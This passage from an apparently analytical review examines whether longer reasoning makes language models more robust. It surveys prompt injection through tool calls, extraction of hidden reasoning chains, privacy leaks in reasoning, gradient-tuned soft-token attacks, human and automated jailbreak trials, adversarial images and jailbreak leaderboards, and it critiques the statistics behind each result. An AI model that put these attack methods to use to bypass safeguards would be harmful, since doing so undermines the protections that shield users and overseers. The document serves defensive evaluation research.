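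*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a similar split for agents that combine information from several tools. Reasoning reduced leaks in the final response from 89.4% to 81.4%, while some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the chain. But Otroshi Shahreza found that reasoning made Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, leak more in its answers as well. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) told models to reveal a secret only to users who gave a password, and found that reasoning tended to make them worse at withholding it from everyone else. They limited the reasoning models to 400 tokens of output, so their result is weak evidence about long chains.

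Telling a model to keep personal details out of its reasoning does not seem to work. Green and colleagues instructed eight reasoning models to replace such details with placeholders while they reasoned. Seven used a placeholder in about 1% of their reasoning chains or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 5%. Otroshi Shahreza tried a similar instruction on newer models and found no significant reduction in leaks that appeared only in the reasoning.

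### Risks that remain when the reasoning is hidden

Providers can hide the reasoning chain, as OpenAI did with the models in its paper. This removes the simplest route for an attacker, but others remain. Some newer models call external tools, such as a search engine or an email service, while still reasoning. A harmful call takes effect when the model makes it, and a sensible final answer does not undo it. The right measure for this risk is therefore whether even one bad event occurs anywhere in the chain.

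Wu and colleagues simulated tool calls during reasoning with 750 examples in which hostile text is meant to trigger a particular call. The models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, so the researchers explained in the prompt how to write a call and counted the unsafe calls that appeared. The robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% with 100 tokens of reasoning to about 87% with 8,000, though the perfect score may only mean that 100 tokens were too few to write a call. Wu and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and recommend repeating it on commercial models with real tools. The simulation had no approval step, which a developer could require before a risky call runs in a real product.

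Attackers can sometimes extract a hidden chain, too. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate is low, but one success may be enough if the chain contains a password. Wu and colleagues also suggest that longer chains are easier to extract, but they do not show this, and the competition did not test it. OpenAI's researchers appear to have published no reply to any of this.

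Hidden reasoning can also leak through the final answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B refused to answer for 75% of the people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. It answered "no" for most of the others without a diagnosis. The model had looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal is evidence of a diagnosis even to a user who can't see the reasoning.

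## Attackers who adapt, and attacks through images

Most of the tests on open models used static attacks, whereas a real attacker can see how a model responds and try something else. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic calls reliance on fixed test sets a common pitfall, because a model can resist every known attack and still be open to new ones.

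OpenAI's researchers used adaptive attackers as well as static ones. How much those tests prove depends on how much effort the attackers could make.

### The automated and white-box attackers

Zaremba and colleagues used a small reasoning model as their automated attacker. After each failure, it received a description of how the defending model had responded and used it to plan the next attempt. The researchers did not restrict the attacker to a particular strategy. A run ended at the first success or after 25 attempts.

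On arithmetic and on the clear-cut subset of OpenAI's rules, the attacker succeeded less often as the defending model reasoned more. The ambiguous misuse prompts were the exception. But the charts may exaggerate the benefit. According to their captions, the horizontal axis shows the defending model's compute over a whole run. If that means the total, a run that the attacker wins on the first attempt uses little compute and a run with 25 failed attempts uses a lot, even if the model reasons for equally long each time. Robust runs would then appear at the high-compute end simply because they included more attempts. The many-shot charts do not have this problem, because the model responds only once in those tests.

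Twenty-five attempts is also a small number. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker succeeds in 22% of runs with 25 attempts, but 87% of runs with 200. OpenAI measured the attacker's effort by the number of attempts, not by how long the attacker reasoned about each one. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi et al., 2025) reported high success for an automated attacker that itself used more inference-time compute, including against models meant to gain robustness from reasoning.

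Unlike an ordinary user, the white-box attacker could replace part of the input with "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words, and tune them using the model's gradients. Without a limit on the size of these numbers, a modest number of soft tokens brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. With a limit, more reasoning generally helped the model resist, but attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at every level of reasoning tested. The model did worst when the question was hard and the attacker's wrong answer was easy to produce.

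### Forty human testers

In a trial by OpenAI, forty people tried to make o1-preview break the company's rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. In the first phase, they searched for 100 prompts that worked, 20 at each of five levels of reasoning. In the second, the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels, so they tested each level with 80 prompts found at other levels.

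| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Each average number of attempts is based on only 20 successes, and Zaremba and colleagues give no measure of spread. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the gap of 11.6 attempts between the lowest and highest levels would have a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 22. The direction of the gap is probably right, but its size is very uncertain.

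For the transferred prompts, the gap between the lowest and highest levels is 17 percentage points, or about 29 successes against 15. Treating the two sets of 80 as independent samples gives

$$0.36-0.19 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{80}+\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{80}} \approx 0.17 \pm 0.14$$

or an interval of about 3 to 31 points. Again the benefit is probably real and could be anything from slight to large.

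The samples are not fully independent, however, and they are not equally hard. Both levels faced the same 60 prompts, but the other 20 differed because each level faced only prompts found at the other levels. The lowest level therefore faced the prompts that had beaten the highest, and vice versa. A prompt that works on a model reasoning at length is probably stronger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern across different models in a large public hacking competition, where attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too.

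This mismatch probably inflates the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the 60 shared prompts had worked equally often at both levels, the whole difference of 14 successes would have to come from the remaining 20, with something like 16 successes at the lowest level and 2 at the highest. A cleaner design would use one set of prompts, found on some other model, at all five levels.

### Why reasoning helped less with images

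OpenAI also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. One dataset, Attack-Bard, has 200 photographs whose pixels researchers altered slightly so that Google's Bard would misidentify what they show. The attack succeeds if the model names the wrong object. The alterations were not tailored to o1, so this is an easier test than a white-box attack.

More reasoning helped only a little. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of compute, a difference of about 14 images. On the arithmetic tasks, it had fallen towards zero.

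McDonald and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think attacks through images take effect before the model starts reasoning. A model that accepts images first passes the picture through an image encoder, which turns pixels into a form the language model can use. If the alteration corrupts this step, the model reasons about the wrong picture. In one of their examples, a model with no special training described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a category based on that description, it chose "seashore", even with much more reasoning. With a description from a more robust model, "a black bird, possibly a duck", Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

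They hypothesize from this that, in general, extra inference-time compute protects a model more when the components of the attacked input are closer to its training data. A model can apply a rule to an attacked image only if it can still interpret the image, and adversarial training on similar alterations is one way to make that possible.

### Three models with different training

McDonald and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing three related models. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had an image encoder with light adversarial training, and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had adversarial training in both pretraining and later tuning.

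In the first experiment, a white-box attacker altered an image to make the model produce an insulting sentence. The researchers ran the attack with and without a specification in the prompt that the model should ignore any text in the image. They recorded the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns the target sentence a low probability, so a high loss is good for the defender.

| Model | Loss after 300 steps, no specification | Loss after 300 steps, with specification |
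|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The specification helped the most robust model a great deal, made little difference to the middle one and did not help the weakest. The hypothesis predicts this order, but the figures are averages of only two runs, and the two runs for LLaVA-v1.5 without the specification differed widely. The figures also measure loss rather than success rate. The attack on Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 was already failing without the specification, and adding the specification made it fail by a wider margin. The specification had little effect when the researchers did not write the start of the model's answer for it.

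This experiment changed the instructions, not the amount of reasoning. The second came closer to testing the effect of compute, which the researchers added crudely by repeating part of the specification up to five times. They counted how many steps the attacker needed to make the model misstate an object's shape, colour or texture, averaging over four images. Under a strong attack, going from no specification to five repetitions raised the count from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5. When the researchers allowed only smaller alterations to the images, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 also gained clearly, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, since a smaller alteration leaves the image closer to the training data.

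But reading a sentence five times is not much like reasoning. In the printed example, the repeated sentence described the ball as round and the prompt told the model to trust the text over the image, so the model could have answered without using the image. For the most robust model, the first copy of the sentence also produced most of the gain, raising the count from 25.4 to 50.8.

In a third experiment, which did use reasoning, McDonald and colleagues asked the models to identify the Attack-Bard images either at once or after writing out their thoughts. Writing out their thoughts raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, using a strict threshold of 0.01. LLaVA-v1.5's gain would have been significant at the more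 usual 0.05, and it was only nine images smaller than the largest gain. Two much larger models without adversarial training, which gained 0.5 and 5.0 points, provide better evidence than this comparison.

### Hardening the image encoder

The most direct test used a real reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. McDonald and colleagues set the length of its reasoning by budget forcing and ran each condition 30 times on the Attack-Bard images. Thousands of tokens of reasoning added little robustness to the original model. After they hardened its image encoder with fairly brief adversarial training, longer reasoning improved robustness significantly, though they show the gain only in graphs, without exact numbers.

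This is good evidence for the hypothesis because it compares the same language model with and without a hardened encoder. But more hardening did not always increase the gain from reasoning. Some training settings gave the model high accuracy on attacked images from the start, with somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary ones, and these versions gained less from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available benefit. So reasoning may help most at intermediate levels of robustness, when the model can make out an attacked image but still makes mistakes that further reasoning can correct.

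The hypothesis also makes OpenAI's result less attractive, because part of its appeal was that the method needed no advance knowledge of the attack. If McDonald and colleagues are right, reasoning adds to adversarial training but cannot replace it, at least for images, and adversarial training does need such knowledge.

### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI's claim is about what happens when the same model reasons more. Testing this claim requires varying reasoning effort while keeping the model fixed, which most recent evaluations do not do.

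Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents that used simulated tools such as medical databases. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against each of the 22 models. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, while longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports "limited correlation" between robustness and inference-time compute, but the body of the paper calls the evidence inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is fairer, since only two models were directly compared with different amounts of reasoning.

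Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic now reports results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark of fixed attacks instead of the one built from this competition, because its models had scored at or near the maximum on the older benchmark for several releases. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes separate tests with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic ran these tests with reasoning on and off, which makes them the most useful recent evidence. The figures below are for prompt injection attacks, without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

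| Model | Task | Attack success rate, reasoning off | Attack success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.29% | 0.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 0.41% | 0.56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.39% | 0.54% |

Reasoning more than halved the attack success rate in two of the six comparisons. In the other four, the rate was slightly higher with reasoning on. Some of these increases are probably noise. In computer use, for example, every successful attack on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. For Opus 4.8 in the same setting, reasoning increased the share of attempts that succeeded but reduced the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded from nine to seven.

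The card compares only two settings, so it cannot show whether robustness keeps rising with longer reasoning. The coding test is also not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan's attacker learned on an earlier set of models and then attacked the newer ones. In the computer-use test, the attacker learned directly on the test scenarios.

The difference between model generations is much larger than the effect of reasoning. On coding with reasoning off, the attack success rate fell from 17.44% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Opus 5. Longer reasoning cannot explain that drop, which is probably due to better training. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute says the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies similarly credits developers' effort and investment rather than greater intelligence. The institute had still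 broken every model it tested.

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) tried 1,500 static combinations of known jailbreak techniques on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They did not vary reasoning effort. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of the requests in one area. A random search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000.

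Timm and colleagues write that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, but their design does not test this. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest reasoning level available, and both were jailbroken. They used only a medium level to screen the two models that resisted. The models have different safeguards, so comparing them does not show how reasoning affects any one model. The Grok and Gemini results do show that a high reasoning setting is not enough to stop even static attacks. The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks because of their cost, although Timm and colleagues note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

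Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports results on the newer Gray Swan benchmark with reasoning turned on for every model, so they do not test the claim either. They do show how much a static benchmark's score depends on the attacks it includes. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the chance was 4.8%. Part of the increase may have come from an older model, which answered some of the requests that Anthropic's safety filters flagged in the September test.
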